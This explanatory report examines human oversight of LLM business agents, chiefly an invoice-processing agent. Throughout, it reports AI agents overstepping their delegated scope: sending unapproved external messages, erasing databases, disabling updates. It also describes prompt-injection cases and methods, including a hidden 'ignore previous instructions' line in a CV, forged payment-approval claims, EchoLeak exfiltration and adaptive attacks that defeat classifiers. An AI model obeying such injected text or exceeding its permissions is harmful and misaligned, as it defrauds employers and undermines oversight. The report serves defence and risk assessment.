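# Human oversight of LLM-based business systems when security cannot be fully guaranteed

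## What LLM-based business systems are and what overseeing them means

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text. Companies now connect LLMs to their email, accounts and other software, so the text a model produces can answer a customer, update a record or prepare a payment. An LLM-based business system is software in which an LLM reads business content and produces answers or actions that the organisation relies on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. LLM-based systems need oversight partly because they make ordinary mistakes. Text that a system reads can also steer it, a security weakness particular to language models that nobody has a dependable way to prevent.

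### From predicting text to taking actions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes which token is likely to come next given all the tokens so far, adds it, and repeats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers train such a model. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. In post-training, they refine the result, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Developers don't write rules for handling invoices, so nobody can read the code to find out what the model will do with an invoice unlike any it has processed before.

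The same report distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. In a business system, the software around the model assembles a prompt, a single text containing the company's instructions, the request and any relevant documents. The model's reply is also only text, so the model acts through tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something, such as read a file, send an email or make a payment. The prompt describes the available tools and the format for requesting them. When the model's output contains a request in that format, ordinary software carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces an answer instead of another request.

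Many products make these connections through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for linking models to tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found support for it in 20 of the 30 widely used products it documented. Under any standard, the model only produces a request, and other software does the reading, sending or paying. A company can therefore apply limits or require a person's approval before the request is carried out.

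When an LLM-based system only drafts text, a person decides whether to act on it. For example, a clerk asks for a reply to a supplier, reads it, corrects it and sends it. An agent is an LLM-based system that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, without a person directing each step. This makes it considerably harder to oversee. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a chatbot's user has one output to judge, while an agent's user faces a stream of intermediate actions that arrive faster than anyone can properly review them. Staufer and colleagues found that in six of the 30 products, a deployed agent can start on an event such as a new email and finish the task with no person involved. Whether a person must approve an action can also depend on a setting. HubSpot's business agents require approval for actions by default, but a customer can configure automatically triggered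 ones to run without it.

### An agent that handles supplier invoices

For example, a manufacturer might use an LLM agent to process invoices from a few hundred suppliers, most of whom email them as PDFs. The agent starts when a message reaches the accounts mailbox. Software extracts the supplier's name, the amounts and the bank details. The agent finds the supplier in the company's register, then compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of what the warehouse received, a check that accountants call a three-way match. If everything agrees, it writes a draft entry in the accounts and adds the invoice to the next batch of payments. Otherwise, it emails an employee or the supplier with a question. A finance manager releases the batch to the bank.

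| Part | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Supplier emails and PDF invoices; the supplier register; purchase orders; delivery records; past invoices; the company's own instructions |
| Tools | Text extraction; search in the accounting system; draft entries; payment batches; outgoing email |
| Permissions | Reads the mailbox and purchasing records; creates drafts and batches; proposes new suppliers and changes to bank details; cannot release money |
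| People | The supplier; the accounts clerk who supervises the agent; the finance manager who releases payments; the administrator who sets permissions; the internal auditor |

Similar products are already on sale. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that monitors a mailbox, drafts purchase invoices and asks a human "agent supervisor" for help when it cannot identify the supplier. The supervisor can have it create a new supplier record, which stays blocked until a colleague clears it, because companies usually telephone a new supplier's finance department to confirm the bank account. The agent has its own user identity, so its entries can be traced. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it only creates drafts and never posts an invoice by itself. Microsoft scheduled a preview of three-way matching for January 2026.

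Other vendors have agents that prepare payments. Coupa (2026), which sells purchasing software, reported that its payment agent assembled 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million, or about $8,400 each, into 14 batches during its first five weeks in production. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* stressed that a person or a separate system still had to approve their release. The article suggests that people may eventually handle only the exceptions, such as a supplier that suddenly changes its bank account, an unusually large invoice, or a payee nobody has paid before. Those are sensible exceptions to keep, since a fraudster generally needs a new payee or a changed account to divert a payment.

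It matters a great deal who can supply each input in the table. Purchase orders and delivery records come from the company's own staff, but emails and PDFs can come from anyone who knows the address.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is the placing of text in a model's input to make it act against the wishes of the people it works for. In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's system instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then adds each candidate's CV to the prompt. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A recruiter looking at the page would not notice the text, but the model receives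 it and may act on it.

Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later process. It works because the model receives the company's instruction and the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens, with no enforced boundary between them. David C thinks it may never be possible to prevent such attacks completely. In the invoice example, the hidden line might say that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the finance manager has already approved the new account.

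*Exercise caution when building off LLMs* (David C, August 2023) advises organisations to treat LLM products like beta software, which they might not allow to make transactions on a customer's behalf. It gives the hypothetical example of a bank's chat assistant that reads a malicious instruction in a transaction's reference field and sends the customer's money to the attacker.

In such cases, the attacker gains the use of someone else's permissions. Computer security has an older name, the confused deputy, for a trusted program that is tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 account of an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates programmers' code, had permission to write in its own folder so that it could keep usage statistics there.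 The same folder held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy traced the trouble to the compiler's having authority from two sources, its user and its own folder licence, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. His remedy was to make each file reference carry its own permission, so that debugging output could go only where the user had a right to put it. David C accepts the comparison but doubts that the remedy would work for an LLM, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". Besides mixing up whose permission it is using, as the compiler did, a language model can mix up whose instructions it is following.

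He therefore tells designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the system's tools. This assumption sets the system's exposure, which is the most harm it could do, given its access and powers, before someone stops it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, illustrates a large exposure with an invented company that gives its procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action ran under the agent's trusted identity.

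### Three sources of harm

The invoice agent can do damage without an attacker, and an attacker does not always need prompt injection. A forged invoice with no hidden instructions may deceive the agent much as it would deceive a clerk.

Harm can also come from a misunderstood instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid restarts. In the accounts department, a manager might write "clear the backlog by Friday", meaning that staff should chase the missing paperwork, but the agent might add every waiting invoice to the payment batch, including those with no delivery record. This is overreach, an action by the system beyond what it was asked to do, whether or not an attacker is involved.

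An agent can also make mistakes when the instruction is clear and nobody is attacking. It may read 1,250.00 as 125,000 or pick the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names. Microsoft's FAQ warns customers that its agent's supplier matches and account classifications can be inaccurate. Mitchell and colleagues describe other errors specific to agents, such as calling a real tool with the wrong parameters or misreporting what a tool returned. Such errors can be serious. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites a coding agent from the company Replit that erased databases.

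The distinction affects what a company can learn from testing. If the agent misreads one invoice in 500 on last year's files, that rate is a fair guide to next year's errors, provided the invoices stay similar. It is a poor guide to the success of an attacker, who can keep trying until some invoice works and then send more like it. Misunderstandings fall somewhere in between, since they depend on how staff phrase their requests. The distinction also affects which safeguards work. A filter for hidden text won't catch a misplaced decimal point, but a ceiling on each payment limits the loss from that payment whatever the cause. Some risk, called residual risk, will remain after all available safeguards are in place. David C advises that if a system's security cannot tolerate this risk, the task may be a poor use of an LLM.

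### When the person comes in

People use "human in the loop" for very different arrangements. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort them by what happens when the person does nothing. If the process cannot finish without a human contribution, the person is in the loop and works as a "gate". If it finishes by default and the person can step in to change or prevent the result, the person is on the loop and works as a "switch". When the clerk is ill, no payments go out under "pay once the clerk approves", but all of them go out under "pay at five o'clock unless the clerk objects", even though an older scale of automation places the two arrangements on neighbouring steps.

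Oversight can begin before the agent handles any invoices. The finance manager might rule that the agent may never change bank details and that any invoice above €10,000 must go to a person. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as setting an agenda in advance, made up of rules, constraints and the conditions under which the agent must hand over to someone. Every design choice limits what a system does later, but Baum and Laux count such a choice as human involvement in a running system only if it concerns a particular deployment and people can revise it in light of how the system behaves. A payment ceiling that the finance manager reviews each quarter therefore counts, while a limit that the vendor fixes once for every customer does not.

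The next opportunity for oversight is just before an action. An approval gate, enforced by software outside the model, holds an action until a person decides whether it should proceed. The software needs to be outside the model because if the model's own output determined when to ask for approval, injected text could persuade it not to ask. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise want designers or operators, not the agent, to determine when an action needs approval. A gate guarantees that a person makes the decision, but that person may still miss a bad payment.

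People can also watch the agent at work and interrupt it, if they are present, can see what it is doing and have a control that stops it. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products, but none for four that run autonomously. An invoice agent that starts whenever an email arrives, even at three in the morning, is hard to watch. Coding agents are easier to watch because the developer who set the task is often at the keyboard. The 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed configured their agents, planned the work jointly with them before it began, monitored them in real time and reviewed the results. Twelve of the 17 worked for the researchers' own employer, so the study is better evidence of what people do than of how common each practice is. Joint planning has no obvious place in handling an accounts mailbox, where nobody is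 present when the agent starts.

The audit comes last. An auditor might check a sample of the month's payments against the original invoices, or look for patterns that can't be seen in any single invoice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls the latter systemic oversight and gives the example of a designer who notices over many tasks that a model's performance is drifting, and eventually retrains it. Baum and Laux distinguish this from timely intervention by whether the action has taken effect, however many hours have passed. If the clerk reviews Monday's batch on Tuesday morning and the bank receives it on Tuesday afternoon, the clerk can still stop a payment. If the bank received it on Monday night, the review can only improve later batches, unless a rollback is possible. A rollback returns data, settings or the system's powers to an earlier known state. The company can reverse an entry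 in its own accounts, but it may not be able to recover a transfer that has reached a fraudster's bank.

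## Why the security gap stays open

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a weakness that security specialists have known about for nearly 30 years and that programmers have learned to prevent. SQL is the language that programs use to query a database. Suppose a website asks for a supplier's name and pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can change what the command does, and may be able to read or alter the whole database. David C wrote his December 2025 article because many security specialists assume that prompt injection is the same kind of problem and can be fixed in the same way.

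### What databases have and language models lack

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and sends the text separately. The database determines what the command will do before it handles the text, so no text can become part of the command, even text that no programmer foresaw. This works because a database handles instructions and data differently, carrying out the instructions and storing or looking up the data.

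A language model does not separate instructions from data, since it only predicts the next token from everything in its prompt. If an invoice agent's prompt contains the company's rule that bank details must not change and a supplier's email announcing a change, nothing in the computation guarantees that the model will follow the rule. Developers can make it more likely to do so. David C lists three lines of research: software that detects injection attempts, training that teaches a model to prioritize its instructions over anything in the data that resembles an instruction, and markings that show the model which part is data. He thinks such techniques can make attacks harder, but all of them try to add a distinction that the technology itself lacks. He is wariest of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways, and he tells buyers to beware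 of any product whose seller claims that it can "stop" prompt injection.

He also worries about timing. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults became normal only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. Companies are now building language models into most of their applications at a similar pace, but with no known equivalent of the parameterised query to protect them.

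Strictly, the argument rules out a guarantee of security but doesn't establish how often a model will fail. In principle, a model could fail so rarely that few businesses would care. Accounts clerks have no equivalent of a parameterised query either, yet they seldom mistake a supplier's letter for an order from the finance manager. David C allows for this possibility, since he does not claim to have proved that a fix is impossible.

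Two weeks later, OpenAI took much the same view in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it unlikely ever to be fully "solved". OpenAI had just updated Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, after its own testing turned up a new class of attacks. The company had trained a language model to attack the agent, rewarding it for injections that worked. This attacker could try a draft in a simulator, read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft before committing to it. It found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email planted in the inbox misled the agent into sending the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trains the agent to resist each new class of attack,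 which it expects will make attacks harder but not end them. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise wrote that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

The comparison with scams suggests a second difficulty. People who fall for a scam usually know who is writing to them but believe a plausible story, so separating instructions from data would not help them.

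### When a false claim looks like a true one

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) bases its argument on this difficulty. In its example, an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, but the agent cannot tell whether the approval happened. If the designer makes the agent disregard all such statements, it will also disregard genuine approvals, and employees will wait for refunds they are owed.

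Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, Contextual Integrity. In this theory, whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions it may move. They apply the same five questions to an agent's actions. An attacker needs to give a false answer to only one of them, chosen so that the action would be appropriate if the answer were true. For example, a fraudster could supply a false condition by writing that the finance manager has approved a new bank account. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian therefore argue that any fixed rule either blocks some legitimate requests or admits some false ones.

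Suppose an agent receives an email saying that a supplier has changed banks, and every check available to the agent gives the same result whether the change is real or a fraudster wrote the email. The agent must then pay the new account with the same probability, *p*, in both cases. Its chance of paying the fraudster is *p*, and its chance of refusing the honest supplier is 1 − *p*. These two error probabilities always add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

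Suppose an accounts department receives 1,000 such emails over some years, and ten are forged. An agent that accepts them all pays ten fraudsters, and one that refuses them all turns away 990 honest suppliers. An agent that accepts half at random pays, on average, five fraudsters and turns away 495 honest suppliers. A better model faces the same trade-off, because nothing in the emails distinguishes the forged ones from the genuine ones.

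Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call their general argument informal, and the theorem in their appendix applies only where an indistinguishable pair exists. They do not show that every deployment contains one. The theorem also takes as given which action is right, though people in a real organisation may disagree about that. More checking can make a pair distinguishable. If the clerk telephones the supplier on a number the company already had on file, the honest case and the forged one no longer look alike, and the theorem stops applying to them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian answer that an attacker can invent an unlimited range of circumstances, while each method of checking covers only some of them. That is a judgement about how agents will be used. It is reasonable for an assistant that handles every kind of email alone, but much weaker for the invoice agent, where only a handful of claims could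 cost the company serious money and a person can check each one.

The trade-off also applies to people. A clerk who had only the email to go on would face the same odds, which is why accounts departments telephone suppliers to check. The argument is therefore a reason not to let anyone, human or machine, act on unverified claims about money. David C's argument is about the model itself, which may follow a stranger's text even when the company has plainly told it not to.

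### The email experiments

To test their claims, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differ only in one clause, which is harmless in one version and falsely implies in the other that the assistant already has permission to reply. Neither version contains the crude commands that injection filters look for. Two widely used classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 on these emails. AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless email, so guessing yields 0.5.

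The test was hard by design, because whether a reply was appropriate depended on what the user had authorised, and the classifiers received only the email. But a company that uses such a classifier to filter its incoming email has the same limitation, and should not expect it to detect a well-written deceptive message.

In the next experiment, a language model was able to send email, but the user had asked only for a summary. Llama 3.3, an older open model, sent a reply anyway in 54.0% of cases when the email contained the false permission and in 49.8% when it did not, so the deception made little difference. SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection, sent replies more often, in 88.2% and 85.1% of cases. On a separate set of 4,300 cruder injections written by people, neither model sent anything. But when the researchers asked for a warning about suspicious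 content, the original model flagged 89.8% of these injections and SecAlign only 54.6%, so training against prompt injection had made the model less useful for detecting it.

The researchers had one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to attack another copy that was working as an email assistant. After each failure, a third model explained what had gone wrong and the attacker tried again, in up to three series of 15 emails. The original emails had worked in one of 150 scenarios (0.67%), while the adaptive attacker succeeded in 96.7%. Repeated attempts explain only part of the increase, because the attacker's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases. Most of the successful emails made a stranger's claim look like the user's own earlier consent. The best of them, sent unchanged to other models, worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

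The assistant was an easy target partly because its instructions told it to send emails when that seemed appropriate, without asking the user first, and the attacker had a copy of those instructions. The harm was an unauthorised email, not a payment. A business could get a very different outcome by requiring approval before the same model acts. The gap between the two percentages is still relevant to other systems, because this assistant would have passed a test with a fixed set of emails as more than 99% safe.

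Two smaller experiments had no attacker. In the first, a colleague's email thread combined a task the assistant was allowed to do, such as updating a tracker, with a message to an outsider that nobody had approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. After the user stated that external messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models stopped sending them. In the second, a user delegated a job without saying what lay outside it, and the models carried out between 30% and 36% of requests that went beyond it. When the models had a record of earlier, ordinary requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 24% for the other two. Setting an explicit boundary is an easy way to reduce this kind of overreach, but it won't do much against someone who forges permission to cross the boundary.

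### Attackers who adapt

The same switch from fixed to adaptive attacks had already overturned much of the research on defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the developer's rules. Their designers had typically tested them on lists of known attacks, or with automated methods that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence. Their programs wrote candidate attacks, scored the results and repeatedly revised the promising ones. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

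Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. The defences against prompt injection included all three approaches on David C's list.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
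| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier screens for injections | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A classifier of the same type | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and flags tool calls that recur | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knows the method |

On the standard list of attacks, the two defences in the first row had let through as little as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's designers had reported 2%. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the successful injections resembled ordinary office procedure. A classifier strict enough to catch them would also have blocked much legitimate text. Stacking several classifiers did not solve the problem.

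These attackers had advantages that a real fraudster may lack. They could use as much computing power as they wanted, and in the tests of classifiers they received the classifier's confidence score after every try. Someone who emails a forged invoice to a manufacturer gets no such feedback. However, human contestants, who had less information, collectively broke every defence in a selected group of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The researchers still think classifiers are worth having, because they stop careless and opportunistic attacks. Their main conclusion is that an evaluation can show that a defence is broken, but failing to break it does not prove it sound. This is also why David C puts more weight on ordinary software limits around the agent than on keeping malicious text out.

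### How far the models had improved by July 2026

Nasr and colleagues tested defences from 2025 and earlier, and models have since become much harder to mislead. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published unusually detailed figures in its July 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5. Some of the figures come from a benchmark that the testing company Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. The benchmark grew out of the public attack competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and its builders chose attacks that had worked on several models.

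Attackers given one try succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases, rising to 2.0% with 15 tries. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Muse Spark was the most resistant model from any other company, at 16.5% within 15 tries. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards of their own.

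These attacks were fixed, so the results from adaptive attackers are more informative. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in three kinds of work. The safeguards in the last column are probes that check incoming text for injections. For the browser, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, and Anthropic calls this combination auto mode.

| Kind of work | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
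|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (40 scenarios, 200 tries each) | 7.03% of tries; 23 scenarios | 0.56%; 13 scenarios | 0.18%; 4 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen (14 scenarios, 200 tries each) | 7.14%; 7 scenarios | 0.54%; 1 scenario | 0.25%; 1 scenario |
| Web browsing (129 scenarios, 10 tries each) | 31.5%; 81 scenarios | 3.70%; 11 scenarios | 0%; 0 scenarios |

A fall from 31.5% to 3.70% between one model and the next is very large, and the safeguards then removed what was left. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) says that prevention is impossible in general but that blocking specific cases is getting much better. However, the attacker behind the coding figures had trained on an earlier set of models, so it had not adapted to Opus 5 in the way that Nasr and colleagues recommend.

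The best-known result comes from Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the test, which compared Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with OpenAI's Codex. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. An attempt counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the laboratory, such as stolen data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three newest Claude models of the time, each running in auto mode. Forty-two attempts (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, which also checks proposed actions automatically.

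That zero is mostly due to the models themselves. With the safeguards switched off, attacks on the newest Claude models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The difference between the two companies' products is also less certain than it appears from the figures, because Trajectory Labs connected both agents to the web through its own software and did not test the protections in either company's browser extension. Anthropic adds that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the results.

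### What zero successes in 720 attempts prove

Even when every attempt in a test fails, the true success rate may be above zero. Suppose each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of succeeding. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 720 attempts, this is 3/720, or 0.42%. If the true success rate were higher than that, the chance of all 720 attempts failing would be less than 5%.

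But the 720 attempts were ten tries at each of 72 scenarios, and a model that resists an injection once will probably resist it again. In the extreme case, the repeats add no information and only the 72 scenarios count as independent. The bound is then 3/72, or about 4%, and it applies to the share of new scenarios in which an attacker would get through.

Other results suggest that successful attacks do cluster in this way. In the computer-screen test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded on about 15 of 2,800 tries, all in the same scenario. In the coding test, the success rate per try was almost identical, but the roughly 45 successes were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios. The average per attempt does not show this difference. Results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, also suggest clustering. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on it through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the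 time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would have produced at least one success in 98% of cases. The figure had reached only 78.6% by the 200th attempt, so attacks must have kept failing in some scenarios however often the attacker tried. Repeated attempts still clearly helped the attacker, even with safeguards on, when the figure reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt.

The choice of bound matters a good deal for the invoice agent. Suppose 20 malicious invoices arrive in a year, each a new attack of about the same quality as those in the test. At a success rate of 0.42%, the chance that at least one gets through is about 8%. At 4%, it is about 56%. Both rates are upper bounds, and the true ones may be far lower. Applying them to the invoice agent also assumes that handling invoices is about as risky as the coding and browsing tasks Trajectory Labs used, which nobody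 has shown.

Neither bound covers an attacker who adapts. The rule of three applies only to future attacks drawn from the same pool as those in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not included in the results, so every model in the comparison faced attacks designed for a different model. This makes the comparison between products fair, but the results are a poor guide to the risk from someone who studies the current version and builds an attack for it.

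Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, made a similar objection the day after Anthropic's announcement. In July, an Anthropic employee had told Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison wrote that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, passed on a report from Johann Rehberger, whom he considers one of the most credible security researchers. Rehberger had found an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. This figure and the zero in 720 measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. But a company that had read 0.42% as its risk from a determined attacker would have underestimated that risk by a factor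 of almost 200. Anthropic's announcement had said that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals attack only when they expect it to be profitable, so they may try less hard than red-teamers, whom companies invite to attack their systems. In a study published in April 2026, Google looked for injections that people had actually placed on the public web. The researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that stores two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot, for familiar injection phrases. They then used Google's Gemini model to flag passages that seemed suspiciously out of place, and checked those by hand. This filtering was necessary because most of the initial matches came from articles about prompt injection.

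Many of the injections Google's researchers found were harmless or merely self-serving. Some site owners wanted visiting AI assistants to talk in a silly way, and others wanted them to recommend a business or leave the site. A small number of injections aimed to steal data, and several sites carried commands for assistants to delete their users' files. Google judged even these to be crude, mostly the work of individuals running experiments or playing pranks, and found little sign of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. However, malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The study gives no totals, so the significance of the increase is hard to judge. The researchers also acknowledge that searching for familiar phrases might miss injections with less common wording.

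In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages in a set of 1.2 billion web addresses, or roughly one page in 100,000. A few recurring templates accounted for most of them. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code, so they were meant for machines. The intended targets included customer-support agents, hiring systems and search tools. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, the researchers found limited compliance with the injected instructions. It reached 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell when models received the page with its structure intact. Google and the security company Forcepoint both reported real cases in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

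For a company with an invoice agent, these counts are only partly reassuring. They cover public web pages, where an attacker plants text for any assistant that happens to read it. A fraudster who wants to redirect a supplier's payment would email the accounts mailbox, and no web archive contains that email. Google also left out most social media, since Common Crawl skips sites that require a login. Its researchers explain the low quality of the attacks by the effort required and the likely return. Injections used to be difficult to write, and the agents that fell for them often could not carry out the harmful action reliably. They expect both to change as agents become more capable and attackers use agents themselves. Attackers also have more reason to put effort into targeting an agent that can prepare payments than a chatbot that summarises web pages.

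## Limiting what the system can read, reach and change

An attacker who fools a language model can do only what the surrounding software lets the model do. If the invoice agent has no tool for changing bank details, a hidden instruction in a PDF cannot make it change them. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers a rule of thumb for how strict to make these limits: anything an agent can do for a user, it can also do by mistake or for an attacker.

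### EchoLeak and the lethal trifecta

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a business's internal data by sending an employee a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case, which involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. The employee did not have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot about their work, it could retrieve the outsider's email along with internal documents and follow instructions hidden in the email. Displaying the answer then made the employee's software load content from outside the company, and the request for that content included the internal data.

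Microsoft had a classifier to detect injections, a filter to remove outside links and a list of approved sites from which content could load. The researchers got past all three. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

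Five days after the disclosure, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) named the combination that makes such thefts possible. The system has access to private data, processes text that an attacker can write, and can send information out. Copilot could read the employee's mail and files, it processed the outsider's email, and it could send data out through content that loaded automatically. The theft would have failed if any one of these had been missing.

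Removing any of the three makes the system less useful. Reddy and Gujral recommend never putting an outsider's email in the same prompt as internal documents, but then the assistant can't answer a question that depends on both. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three to restrict without making a system far less useful. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts this ability by limiting web browsing to stored copies of pages and switching off agent mode and the retrieval of images from the web. A malicious instruction in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, and OpenAI warns that data may still escape through connected apps. It advises administrators not to enable any action that changes something in another app unless they are confident that an attacker could not see the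 result.

### The Rule of Two

The lethal trifecta covers only the theft of data. A fraudster who redirects a supplier's payment doesn't need to steal any. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the idea to include such harm. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
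- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant and a spam message telling it to forward the contents of the user's inbox to an attacker. If the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, it never sees the instruction. If it has no access to the inbox's contents, it has nothing valuable to forward. If it can write only to known recipients, it cannot send the contents to the attacker. The attack requires the assistant to read the malicious text, have access to something valuable and be able to act externally, so an assistant with only two of these properties cannot complete it.

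Meta does not allow an agent with all three properties to operate autonomously. It needs supervision, through a person's approval or some other reliable check. The invoice agent has all three because it reads email from anyone, searches the accounts, and creates entries and sends messages. It also starts work when nobody is present. Meta acknowledges that such background processes are hard to fit into the rule, because asking a person for approval may be disruptive or ineffective.

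Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but soon objected that an agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. Meta's diagram labelled every pair "safe", yet an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" means any system that matters, private or not. An agent without access to them could therefore act only somewhere harmless, such as an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

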